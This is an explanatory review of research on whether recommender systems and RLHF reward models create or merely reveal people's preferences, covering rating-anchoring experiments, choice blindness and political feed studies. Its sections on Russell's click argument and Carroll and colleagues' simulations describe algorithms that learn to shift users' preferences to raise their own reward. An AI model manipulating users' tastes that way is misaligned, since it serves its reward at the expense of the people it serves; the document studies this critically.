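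The team also used the model to estimate the effect of changing how Netflix recommends titles. Viewing would fall by about 4% if Netflix switched to matrix factorisation, and by about 12% if it ranked titles by popularity. In both cases, people would watch a narrower range of titles. So according to the model, most viewing doesn't depend on personalised recommendations, and matrix factorisation, a much older method, would achieve a good part of what the current system does. Personalisation matters more for which titles people watch than for how much they watch. The gains were largest for moderately popular titles, probably because subscribers find the big hits without help and few people want the most obscure titles even when Netflix recommends them.

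These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how people choose, since nobody observed Netflix recommending titles by popularity alone for months. The researchers could check part of the model using a randomised experiment in which Netflix altered some recommendations. This let them measure diversion, which is how much viewing moves to each of the other titles when people watch less of one. They compared those measurements with the model's predictions, and the results support its account of how viewers substitute one title for another. The experiment can't test everything else in the model, such as the exact split between selection and targeting.

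Netflix also has a commercial interest in evidence that its recommendations help people find things they want, and it owns the viewing records. This gives outside researchers a reason to try to repeat the analysis, although the finding that about half the difference comes from selection does not make the system look especially good.

### Why watching is weak evidence about liking

Both projects show that recommendations change what people watch. On MovieLens, a recommendation clearly had more effect than a survey question, partly because it led people to find out about the film. On Netflix, the effect depended heavily on who received the recommendation. Both results can be explained by recommendations exposing people to films and informing them about those films, without assuming that anyone's tastes changed.

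They also couldn't easily have detected such a change from viewing alone. When a person chooses a film she hasn't seen, her choice reflects how much she expects to like it, what else is on and how tired she is, but it can't reflect how much she ends up liking it. Replays give some indication of whether a listener enjoyed a song the first time, but people watch most films only once. Whether she finishes the film gives only a little more evidence of whether she liked it.

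Ratings are better evidence of liking, and the MovieLens researchers collected them. They do not report a comparison of average ratings for recommended and withheld films. That comparison would have been a misleading test of whether recommendations shape preferences, because recommendations also change which films people go on to rate.

In their data, for example, people watched 12 out of 1,000 withheld films and 32 out of 1,000 recommended films. We can treat the 32 as 12 films of the kind people would have watched anyway, plus 20 they wouldn't otherwise have watched. Suppose people give the 12 an average of 4.2 stars, because they would have sought these films out themselves, and give the other 20 an average of 3.6. The recommended films then average about 3.8 stars, compared with 4.2 for the withheld films, although the recommendations haven't made anyone like any film less. If the extra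 20 were excellent films that people had never heard of, the average would rise instead, again without any change in taste.

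## Whether being told a prediction changes what people like

A recommendation can change both which films people try and how much they enjoy them, and viewing records don't separate the two effects. Experimenters can remove the first effect by giving everyone the same programme or joke and varying only the predicted rating shown with it. If people who see a high prediction then rate the item higher than people who see a low one, the prediction must have caused the difference.

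### Films people had already seen

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) reports early experiments of this kind on MovieLens. In one, users re-rated films, and some of the "predictions" they saw were their own earlier ratings moved up or down by one point. In another, users rated films for the first time. The site raised or lowered the predictions that some of them saw, while a control group saw unaltered predictions.

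In both experiments, people's ratings moved towards the displayed number. According to innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad*, a skewed prediction could turn a negative rating into a positive one. But users also expressed dissatisfaction with inaccurate predictions. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded that a system that deliberately shows false predictions gains some influence in the short term but eventually loses users' trust.

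Memory makes these results hard to interpret. Sami's lecture slides *Explanations and Interface Variations* (2009) report that users gave about 60% of the re-rated films the same rating as before, and were more consistent when they saw an accurate prediction. So people often weren't sure what they had thought. Someone who watched a film two years ago and can't decide between three stars and four may reasonably take the site's number as a clue. Her rating then changes because she has revised her guess about how much she enjoyed the film at the time.

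### Ratings given straight after viewing

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and Curley (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, avoided the memory problem by having people rate something they had just seen. They showed 206 people at least 20 minutes of the same situation comedy, which was new to all of them. Most also saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, presented as a recommender system's prediction for them. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards, but always before giving their own rating. A control group of 29 saw no prediction.

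The control group gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. People who had seen the high prediction gave it 3.48, and people who had seen the low one gave it 2.78.

The second experiment used a real recommender system, which chose a programme for each of 197 people based on their ratings of other programmes. The researchers showed each person the system's true prediction, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes and then saw 40 more with predicted ratings. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of those predictions by between 0.5 and 1.5 stars.

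In every case in the table, the highest displayed ratings were three stars above the lowest:

| What people rated | People compared | Gap between their ratings, in stars | Gap per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, prediction shown before | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy, prediction shown after | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy, prediction from a system "in its early stages" | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
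| Various programmes, altered real predictions | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered real predictions | 61 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The team often summarises its results by saying that ratings move by about 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed prediction. That figure matches the joke experiment, but television ratings moved only about half as much. The difference in television ratings between high and low predictions was still medium-sized by the usual standards of psychology (0.71 standard deviations for the comedy and 0.53 for the various programmes).

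For jokes, the effect grew steadily with the size of the alteration. The team's 2013 paper, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, also describes the effect as continuous and linear. However, the effect varied a lot between people. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people seem to have ignored the predictions.

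In the second experiment, showing people the system's true prediction made no difference to the average rating. On average, people rated programmes 0.13 stars above the prediction when they saw it and 0.14 stars above when they didn't. Accurate predictions may still have influenced individual ratings. A prediction that is right on average matches what the average rating would have been anyway, so it could pull some people's ratings up and others' down without moving the average.

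The row with the smallest effect comes from people who read that the system was still under development and that its prediction was tentative. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, not only on having a number in mind. That is plausible, and would suggest people treat the prediction as information. But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 stars could well be due to chance.

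### Changed liking or a changed report

To give a rating, a person has to turn an experience into a number. If she enjoyed a comedy episode and is hesitating between three stars and three and a half, seeing a predicted rating of 4.5 might tip her towards the higher number without changing how much she liked the episode.

The timing of the predictions strengthens this objection. A prediction shown after the episode can't have made the jokes funnier while she was watching, yet it moved ratings nearly as much as one shown before. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that the prediction affects people as they decide on a rating. She might still have come to like the episode more in those few seconds, but it is simpler to suppose that she only chose a different number.

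*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) defines preference pollution as an effect of recommendations on the preferences that people state after consuming an item, when everyone assumes there is no such effect. The definition applies whether recommendations change what people like or only what they report. Either change is a problem for a company, because its system learns from the altered ratings and also looks more accurate than it is.

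In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, the same team goes further and writes that recommendations "actually shape" preferences. Its best support for this is a set of experiments in which people named a price. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018), the researchers showed students predicted ratings for songs that they didn't own and asked how much they would pay for each, from 0 to 99 cents. The three experiments had 169 participants in all. The percentages in the table come from the team's own account, which Low (2018), in *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences*, reposted on a blog. The amounts in cents come from the study's appendix:

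| Displayed rating | Listening to a sample | Extra payment per displayed star | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Optional | 3.5 cents | 12% to 17% |
| Real prediction with random error | Optional | 2.2 cents | 10% to 13% |
| Random | Compulsory | 2.0 cents | 8% to 12% |

In a later review, Adomavicius and colleagues put the effect at almost 20%, which is higher than any of these figures. About 10% is a better estimate for people who had to listen before naming a price. That is still notable, because the students could not simply copy a star rating into a box marked in cents, and an answer that costs money is harder to dismiss as politeness towards the experimenter.

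However, the compulsory samples lasted only 30 seconds, which is too short for a buyer to know whether she will like the rest of the song or tire of it after repeated plays. If she believes that a system's prediction of 4.5 stars reflects her taste, she can reasonably treat it as information about the song and offer a little more, even if it didn't change how much she liked the sample. The payments are therefore good evidence that predictions affect more than how people fill in a rating scale, but they don't show that the music sounded better.

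Arbitrary numbers can also affect how much people offer to pay, even when nothing is being recommended. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security numbers, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high digits offered far more. But Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects in similar experiments with ordinary goods, published in 2012. The song results are more believable than that history would suggest, because a predicted rating, unlike a social security number, is relevant to the song. They would be more convincing if an independent team got the same results with whole songs.

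To find out whether predictions change what people like, it would help most to measure their liking again later, without showing the prediction. If a predicted rating made a student like a song more, she should still like it more a week later, when she can no longer see the rating. None of the television, joke or song experiments tested this, because participants saw the predictions and gave their ratings or prices in the same session. Adomavicius and colleagues say researchers have barely studied whether the effect lasts a day, a week or a month.

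Research on prices suggests that the effect of being told a prediction might last. In one set of experiments with real payments, random numbers still affected what people would pay eight weeks later, though less strongly. But people may have remembered roughly what price they gave the first time, so the result doesn't necessarily show a lasting change in what they liked.

### Recommendations without a number

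Many services recommend things without displaying a predicted rating. A music service might offer "ten songs for you", which researchers call a top-N list because it contains the N items with the highest predictions. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021), Adomavicius and his co-authors report three laboratory experiments in which calling a list a recommendation had no detectable effect on how people rated the items. When the lists also displayed predicted ratings, the usual effect appeared.

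This limits what we can infer about the listener who discovered a band through the fourth song on a playlist, because she saw no score. The playlist may have made her expect something good, but merely appearing on such a list had no measurable effect on ratings in the laboratory.

When people rated jokes, seeing the average rating from other users influenced them about as much as seeing a prediction made for them, and seeing both had no greater effect than seeing one. The team also tried seven ways of presenting a prediction. Graphics influenced ratings less than numerals did, at least when people answered in numbers, but none of the designs removed the effect entirely. Part of the shift therefore seems to come from how easily people can carry a displayed number over to their answer, which supports the view that predictions partly change what people report rather than what they like.

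Another experiment found no detectable effect of popularity labels on which songs people bought. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) had 1,107 people, nearly all university students, explore ten American hits from 1968 that hardly any of them knew. Each participant had €1.98, enough to download two songs at €0.99 each. A control group saw only the songs. Other groups saw star ratings or download counts that reflected the control group's choices. Another group saw a suggestion after their first download for a second song that people with the same first choice had often picked.

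None of this detectably changed any song's share of the downloads. People who saw download counts listened more, averaging 14.6 plays instead of 13.0, but they didn't choose different songs. But the first slot on the screen got up to 5% more downloads than the others, although the researchers assigned songs to slots at random.

Antenore and colleagues suggest that people rely on labels when there is too much to explore, and make up their own minds when they have time. Their students spent nearly 17 minutes on ten songs, whereas earlier music experiments that found strong effects of popularity had offered 48. This is a reasonable explanation, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, such as a rise in one song's share from 10% to 14%. Each group made only a few hundred downloads, and the researchers set a strict threshold because they were testing ten songs at once. The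 stars also showed how popular each song was among similar students, so the highly rated songs were mostly ones the students would have chosen anyway. The researchers didn't try giving five stars to the least popular song.

### Telling people that they match

The dating site OkCupid calculated a match percentage for pairs of users from their answers to questions. In a 2014 blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, its co-founder Christian Rudder described an experiment in which the site took pairs whose real score was 30% and showed some of them a score of 90%.

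People sent more first messages when the site displayed a high score. Rudder also measured how often a first message led to an exchange of at least four messages. Among pairs with a real score of 30%, this happened 10% of the time when the site displayed the real score and 17% of the time when it displayed 90%. Among pairs whose real and displayed scores were both 90%, it happened 20% of the time. Rudder concluded that merely suggesting to people that they are a good match makes them like each other.

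The messages don't quite show that a high score made people like each other more. A woman who believes a man is a 90% match might answer a dull second message because she expects the conversation to improve, though she may like him no more than she would have otherwise. The high score also changed who wrote at all, so the two sets of conversations didn't begin with the same kinds of people. Rudder didn't report how attracted people were after meeting, which would have been much better evidence.

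OkCupid's 30% matches may also have been nearly as promising as its 90% matches, because questionnaires in the speed-dating studies predicted almost nothing about which particular strangers would attract each other. If so, users could have gotten along with people the site would normally have steered them away from, and the false score led them to find out.

### Adverts as descriptions of a person

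A prediction about someone's taste also implies something about the person. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek studied adverts that companies target at people based on what they have searched for or bought online. In four studies, people who believed an advert was targeted at them this way inferred that the company had formed a view of what they were like, and then adjusted their view of themselves to match.

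People who thought an advert for an environmentally friendly product had reached them because of their browsing came to see themselves as greener. This made them more interested in the product and more willing to support an environmental charity that the advert hadn't mentioned. The second result matters more here because information about the product can't explain it. The change in how people saw themselves seems to have affected what they wanted to do.

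The effect occurred only when the description fitted people's past behaviour at least moderately well. Someone who never thinks about the environment won't become an environmentalist because an advert treats her as one. The targeted advert seems to have worked by drawing attention to a trait that people already showed to some extent in their behaviour, and strengthening it. Much of the evidence is about what people intended to buy, and the studies don't show that they enjoyed the products more.

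### Coming to prefer what one did not choose

Evidence that false information about a person's taste can alter it comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they have received something other than what they chose. In the 2005 study that introduced the idea, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

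The same group later ran a tasting stall in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers compared two jams or two teas, picked a favourite and tasted it again. The researchers secretly switched some of the jars before the second tasting. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

People can fail to notice a switch without their preferences changing, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested for a change in preference in 2014. After the usual switch of the faces, people chose between the same pairs again and rated each face separately. They were now more likely to pick the faces they had originally rejected, and found them more attractive. The researchers had only led people to believe they had chosen those faces, without praising the faces or showing ratings for them.

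Political opinions shift in a similar way. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their views on political issues, secretly reversed some of the answers and asked people to check them. The participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the issues again a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also explained the views they supposedly held. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

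These studies include a delayed measurement, which experiments on displayed predictions lack. The delay of a week makes a slip in reporting an unlikely explanation for the results. The studies also suggest how a prediction could have a lasting effect. A listener who believes that a song suits her, and then explains why to a friend, may talk herself into liking it more.

But a card trick gives people much stronger evidence about their own taste than a recommender system does. They have every reason to trust what they take to be their own choice from a minute ago, but they may well doubt a percentage that a company puts on the screen. The participants had also just seen both faces, and many of the faces probably appealed to them about equally. The same mistakes could affect the human choices that developers use to train AI systems, but they don't show that a service could make someone strongly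 like something she dislikes.

### How far a label can move a preference

The third song experiment allows a rough comparison between the influence of a displayed rating and that of existing taste. The students saw random ratings, but the researchers had also calculated real predictions from each student's ratings of at least 50 other songs. According to the appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, an extra star in the displayed rating raised a student's offer by about 2.0 cents. An extra star in the real prediction, which the student didn't see, went with an increase of about 8.5 cents. The students' tastes clearly didn't come from the displayed ratings, although some of the 8.5 cents probably reflects how popular the songs were with everyone.

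In every experiment that measured liking, people had watched the programme, read the joke or seen the face before they judged it. Seeing a prediction of 4.5 stars instead of 1.5 raised their ratings by about half a star for television and one star for jokes. This is enough to turn a lukewarm first impression into a mildly good one, which may last if people give reasons for it or act on it. So a displayed prediction can probably shift a preference while it is forming, but the experiments don't show that it can create one from nothing.

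## Whether months of recommendations change tastes

Showing someone a predicted rating can shift their own rating by about half a star the same day. Critics of recommender systems worry more that a service could change what a person likes over months or years. The best-known argument that services already do this starts from how companies reward their software.

### Russell's argument about clicks

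In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. His argument has four premises:

1. The company designs the algorithm to maximise click-through, which is the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents.
2. The algorithm can get more clicks from people whose choices are more predictable.
3. What people see can change their preferences in ways that make them more predictable.
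4. The algorithm learns to do whatever increases its reward.

Russell concludes that the algorithm will learn to change people's preferences. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

"Predictable" has to mean that people predictably click. Someone who ignores everything is easy to predict but earns the company nothing.

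The fourth premise depends on how the company trains the algorithm. Suppose a news app has 100 recommendations to make to a reader with mixed views. If it always shows her what she is most likely to click on now, she clicks on 20. If it starts with 20 angry articles, she clicks on only 2 of them, but they leave her with a taste for one side's politics. She then clicks on 24 of the remaining 80, for a total of 26.

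A system that maximises only the next click, which researchers call myopic, gains nothing by starting with the angry articles, so it could adopt the second strategy only by accident. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise long-term reward, can learn to give up clicks now for more clicks later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, write that recommenders have traditionally been myopic but that companies increasingly train them for long-term engagement. They also point out that myopic systems can change people's preferences without any incentive to.

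So some systems probably have the incentive that Russell describes. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, asked whether any of them acts on it. The writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences, but doubts that current ones do, because changing people is hard and a system can gain more by showing them what they already want to click on. The writer also distinguishes changing preferences from providing information. Introducing someone to a YouTube channel may make her next clicks easier to predict even if she wants the same things as before.

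One reply cites a 2018 paper on Facebook's use of reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The paper is evidence that a large company had tried the kind of training Russell's argument needs, but not that the notifications changed what anyone wanted. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice.

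### Forecasting a shift in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose a way for a company to estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They calculate an item's value to a user from the two vectors, as in matrix factorisation, but the user's vector can change after every recommendation. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists of items that users saw and the item they chose from each.
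2. Assume a rule that connects preferences to choices. In the rule that Carroll and colleagues use, the chance of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value to the user.
3. Train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. Nobody can observe the preferences themselves, so the training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the rule, match the choices that users made.
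4. Have the new recommender produce a list, simulate the user's choice from it, add both to her history and estimate her preferences again. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how her preferences would change.

To judge whether a shift is worrying, the researchers compare it with the user's initial preferences and with what her preferences would have become if the lists had been random. They call the change under random lists the natural shift, although someone who chooses from random lists is still reacting to what a service shows her.

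No people took part in the test of this method. The researchers generated 10,000 short histories from simulated users and programmed those users to drift towards preferences that would be easier to satisfy. They also made the users' choices less random in certain regions, which gave a recommender a reason to push users there. The table shows the total value of the items that simulated users chose, on average, measured by three sets of preferences:

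| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when its recommendations were judged by the preferences users had when they chose. Their value was slightly negative when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but it lowered the score based on the later preferences by about 30%, which a company might not consider a small loss.

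The figures in the table use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers estimated preferences from the users' choices instead, the long-term recommender looked less harmful than it was. Its score by initial preferences was 1.28 rather than −0.08. The recommender with the penalty still ranked above the one without it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would gain from manipulation, and that real settings may differ. With real users, the network could also mistake a change in beliefs for a change in preferences, a problem that the test avoided. Suppose a reader starts choosing articles in favour of nuclear power because she now believes it is cheap. The network would record a change in her preferences, even if only her beliefs had changed, because the assumed rule explains choices only by preferences and by what is on the list.

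### Models that disagree about how tastes move

Any forecast of this kind depends on how tastes respond to recommendations, and researchers have modelled this in incompatible ways. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people's tastes move towards things they consume and like, and away from things they consume and dislike:

new taste = old taste + η × (how much she likes the item) × item

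They then rescale the new taste to a fixed length. The number η sets how far each item moves it.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that such models should start from effects that psychologists have observed in experiments. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly:

new taste = old taste + γ × (item − old taste)

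Suppose a service plays someone the same song ten times. Liking runs from −1 to 1, and we set η at 0.2 and γ at 0.1, which are invented values. The two formulas then give these results:

| Liking before the first play | After ten plays, Dean and Morgenstern | After ten plays, mere exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| −0.5 | −0.96 | 0.48 |

Both models predict that someone who likes a song will like it more after hearing it repeatedly. If she dislikes it, Dean and Morgenstern's model predicts that repetition will make her dislike it more, while the mere exposure model predicts that she will come to like it. Dean and Morgenstern's model also predicts that repetition won't affect an indifferent listener, so in that model it can only strengthen a like or dislike she already has.

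In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a service can bring a user's enjoyment close to the maximum by finding anything she likes a little and recommending it for ever. There is reason to doubt this, since people tire of songs they hear too often, and Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that boredom has the opposite effect. Because maximising enjoyment is so easy in the model, they study the harder goal of recommending things that people enjoy without changing their tastes. They prove that a suitable mix of items can keep tastes almost unchanged.

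Curmei and colleagues model two more effects. In operant conditioning, tastes move towards things that turn out better than expected and away from things that turn out worse. In hedonic adaptation, enjoyment returns to a person's usual level. The experiments they cite also found changes in both directions. In one, each extra viewing of a product design raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when something drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it.

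These models can't show whether a recommender found a preference or formed it. Curmei and colleagues say in a footnote that their models treat preferences as "purely evolving instead of formed", so users have preferences even for content they have never seen. Carroll and colleagues make the same assumption, as do Dean and Morgenstern, because they also calculate a user's preference for any item by multiplying the item's numbers by the user's. A simulated listener therefore has some degree of liking for every song and never goes from having no preference to having one. Her numbers would be the same whether she had a latent preference or a readiness to acquire one.

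### A simulation of shopping and listening

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening. They started from the real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and tested eight recommenders. Each time a simulated user chose something, she had a fixed probability, which the researchers call the adoption rate, of taking it from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise she chose for herself.

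On Last.fm, users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly by the end of the two years. But from month to month, users' choices became more concentrated at every adoption rate, on both Last.fm and Amazon. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop between users and recommenders gradually narrows what each person consumes.

However, the simulated adoption rates included zero, at which nobody takes any recommendations, so recommendations can't have narrowed those users' choices. A likelier cause is how the simulated users chose for themselves. Of the options they considered, 40% were things they had often chosen before, 40% were popular with everyone and only 20% were new to them. People who choose like that will tend to repeat themselves with or without a recommender.

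The simulation still shows how real data can mislead. Comparing heavy and light users of recommendations on a single date can suggest that recommendations broaden choices, even while everyone's choices are narrowing. The simulation also shows that recommenders can have very different effects on users who follow the same rules. On Amazon, going from no adoption to full adoption of one recommender raised the inequality of sales between products from 0.71 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is close to one product taking all the sales, while another recommender changed it only modestly.

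But the simulation can't show that recommendations change tastes. When simulated users choose for themselves, a formula calculates how much they value an item from its popularity, its rarity, their own past activity and chance. The formula includes nothing about how a song sounds to them, so they have no taste in music that could change.

### Following real listeners and readers

In a study published in 2022, Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen had listeners use a tool for exploring a music genre in four sessions over six weeks. The researchers varied how closely the first playlist matched each person's existing taste, and people could then adjust the balance between their own taste and the genre. The first playlist influenced the balance people chose in the second session, but the influence faded in later sessions.

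The effect of the nudge therefore continued after the session, though not for long. The setting people chose is also a better measure of how adventurous they felt than of how much they liked the music. Because they chose it while using the tool, it doesn't show whether they would have kept exploring the genre after the recommendations stopped.

People can listen to more of a genre without their taste changing. Suppose a service increases the share of jazz on a listener's home page from 5% to 15%, and the share of jazz in what she plays rises by the same amount. She may have grown fonder of jazz, or she may be choosing as she did before from a selection with more jazz in it. If her listening returns to normal when the home page does, the change in recommendations is the better explanation. If it doesn't, her taste still may not have changed, because she may have saved a dozen jazz albums in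 the meantime and can still find them easily.

Rystrøm's study of Amazon book ratings covers a much longer period, 20 years. His measure, barrier to exit, adds up a reader's ratings in a category between an unusual high and an unusual low in their interest. Each rating is weighted by how well the book fits the category. After adjusting for how many books people rated, he found that the barrier grew 1.8% a year, or about 43% in all.

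The measure could have risen even if readers' tastes had remained just as easy to change. For example, the total would grow if people gradually gave books more stars. The data also contained no scores for how well a book fits a category, so Rystrøm had to estimate them from which categories tend to appear together. The early years had few observations, which makes the long-term trend less certain.

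More seriously, the measure covers only readers whose interest fell. If Amazon's recommendations had kept someone's interest in thrillers from ever reaching the unusual low, the analysis would have left her out. Rystrøm concludes that the study is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation. The study also can't show how long any effect lasts, because Amazon never stopped making recommendations.

### Experiments on political feeds

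Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems, and several of the largest concern politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched a random selection of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and included more than 20,000 people on each platform. The researchers reported in 2023 that the people who switched used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content. But they detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

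Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. They altered the recommendations to create the one-sided conditions that critics fear. Their abstract reports no detectable polarising effects from more partisan recommendations. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the results are weak evidence about what months of viewing would do.

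Gauthier and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had missed something by only switching algorithms off. If an algorithm influences people mainly when they first use it, removing it years later might change nothing. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active users of X in the United States to use either its algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment measured the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

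Effects in the table are in standard deviations. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the population past about 5% of people.

| Experiment | Change | Average or planned length | Effect on political attitudes | Time without the recommendations before the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Algorithm off | 3 months | None detected | Up to 3 months |
| Imitation of YouTube | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes | None detected | Questions came straight after viewing |
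| X | Algorithm on | 7 weeks | 0.08 to 0.12 | None, since the algorithm was still on |
| X | Algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected | About 7 weeks |

Among 1,206 people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching on the algorithm moved views in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 25% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and became less favourable to Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and their feelings towards the two parties did not measurably change. The shifts in views seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

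These effects are small, as Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Widmer also pointed out that they appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used such feeds for years. We can't estimate the effect of years of use by multiplying the seven-week change, because the shift might level off once people have seen the new kinds of posts for a while, and the study was too short to show whether it does.

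The emotional tone of posts may matter more than their political side. In a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 election campaign, other researchers moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down people's feeds. This changed how warmly users felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre Spain, an expert noted that experiments that only adjust the political balance of a feed often have little effect. The expert also warned against generalising from the X experiment, because the researchers measured the effect over a short time at the most heated stage of an election.

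### Whether views last without the algorithm

The closest we have to a test of whether the effects of X's algorithm last comes from comparing people who switched it off with people who kept it on. After about seven weeks, the two groups' views were no different. This could mean that the algorithm had never changed the views of those who switched it off, or that its changes lasted.

Gauthier and colleagues prefer the second explanation, because the algorithm also changed which accounts people followed. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. On a chronological feed, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who hadn't. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of accounts people followed.

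So a person's views could persist because she still sees much the same posts. That would be a lasting change in the selection she sees, like the saved jazz albums, and it might not have changed how she would respond to different posts. The researchers also accept that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the study couldn't measure, such as how much control they want over what they read. That could explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect when switching it off did not.

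Political attitudes are also an imperfect stand-in for tastes because they depend heavily on beliefs about the world, much more than enjoying a song does. Someone who reads fifty posts about burglaries may give crime a higher priority because she now thinks there is more of it. The posts would have informed her, even if what she cares about hasn't changed.

Tastes could be easier to change than political attitudes. A person's party often matters to her family and friends, and few people have as much at stake in whether they like folk music. An experiment that finds no effect on party loyalty therefore doesn't show that playlists don't change musical taste. But tastes could also be harder to change, because a listener finds out whether she enjoys a song every time she plays it, while someone with an opinion about a distant war may never have an experience that tests it. The shift in X users'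 opinions is therefore weak evidence that a music service could make a listener enjoy a song she would otherwise find dull.

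## Reward models learned from human choices

A music service ranks songs that other people have already played, but an AI assistant writes a new answer each time. A reward model therefore has to score answers that nobody has rated, usually by predicting what people in general would choose. Users don't normally see the score, so it can affect them only through the assistant's answers, whereas a displayed star rating can sway them directly.

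### From a rater's choice to a user's screen

The usual training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It links raters to users in five steps:

1. The company chooses raters and writes their instructions. Both affect which preferences the raters express.
2. Raters compare pairs of answers. They may apply preferences they already have or form them while reading.
3. Developers fit the reward model to the raters' choices. It can now predict how people would judge an answer that nobody has read.
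4. Developers adjust the assistant so that its answers get higher scores. This changes what users will see, but hasn't yet affected any user.
5. Users read the answers, which can inform them or shape what they like. If the company collects their ratings, it can use them to train the next reward model.

The preferences that enter this process are partly the company's own. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, who said they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. When recruiting raters, they counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. A company can therefore change what a reward model predicts without changing anyone's tastes.

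Training can also turn a mild preference into a nearly universal style. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists 0.8 points higher than the same content in paragraphs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the list about 69% of the time, but an assistant that maximises the reward score would use lists every time. Developers usually limit how far training can move an assistant from its starting point, which weakens this effect.

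Now suppose that after a year of reading the assistant's lists, users choose lists 75% of the time. The assistant would have produced some of this growing taste for lists, but the reward model would seem to have predicted it. These figures are invented to illustrate how a reward model could shape preferences without anyone seeing its predictions.

### Whether raters have a preference before they compare

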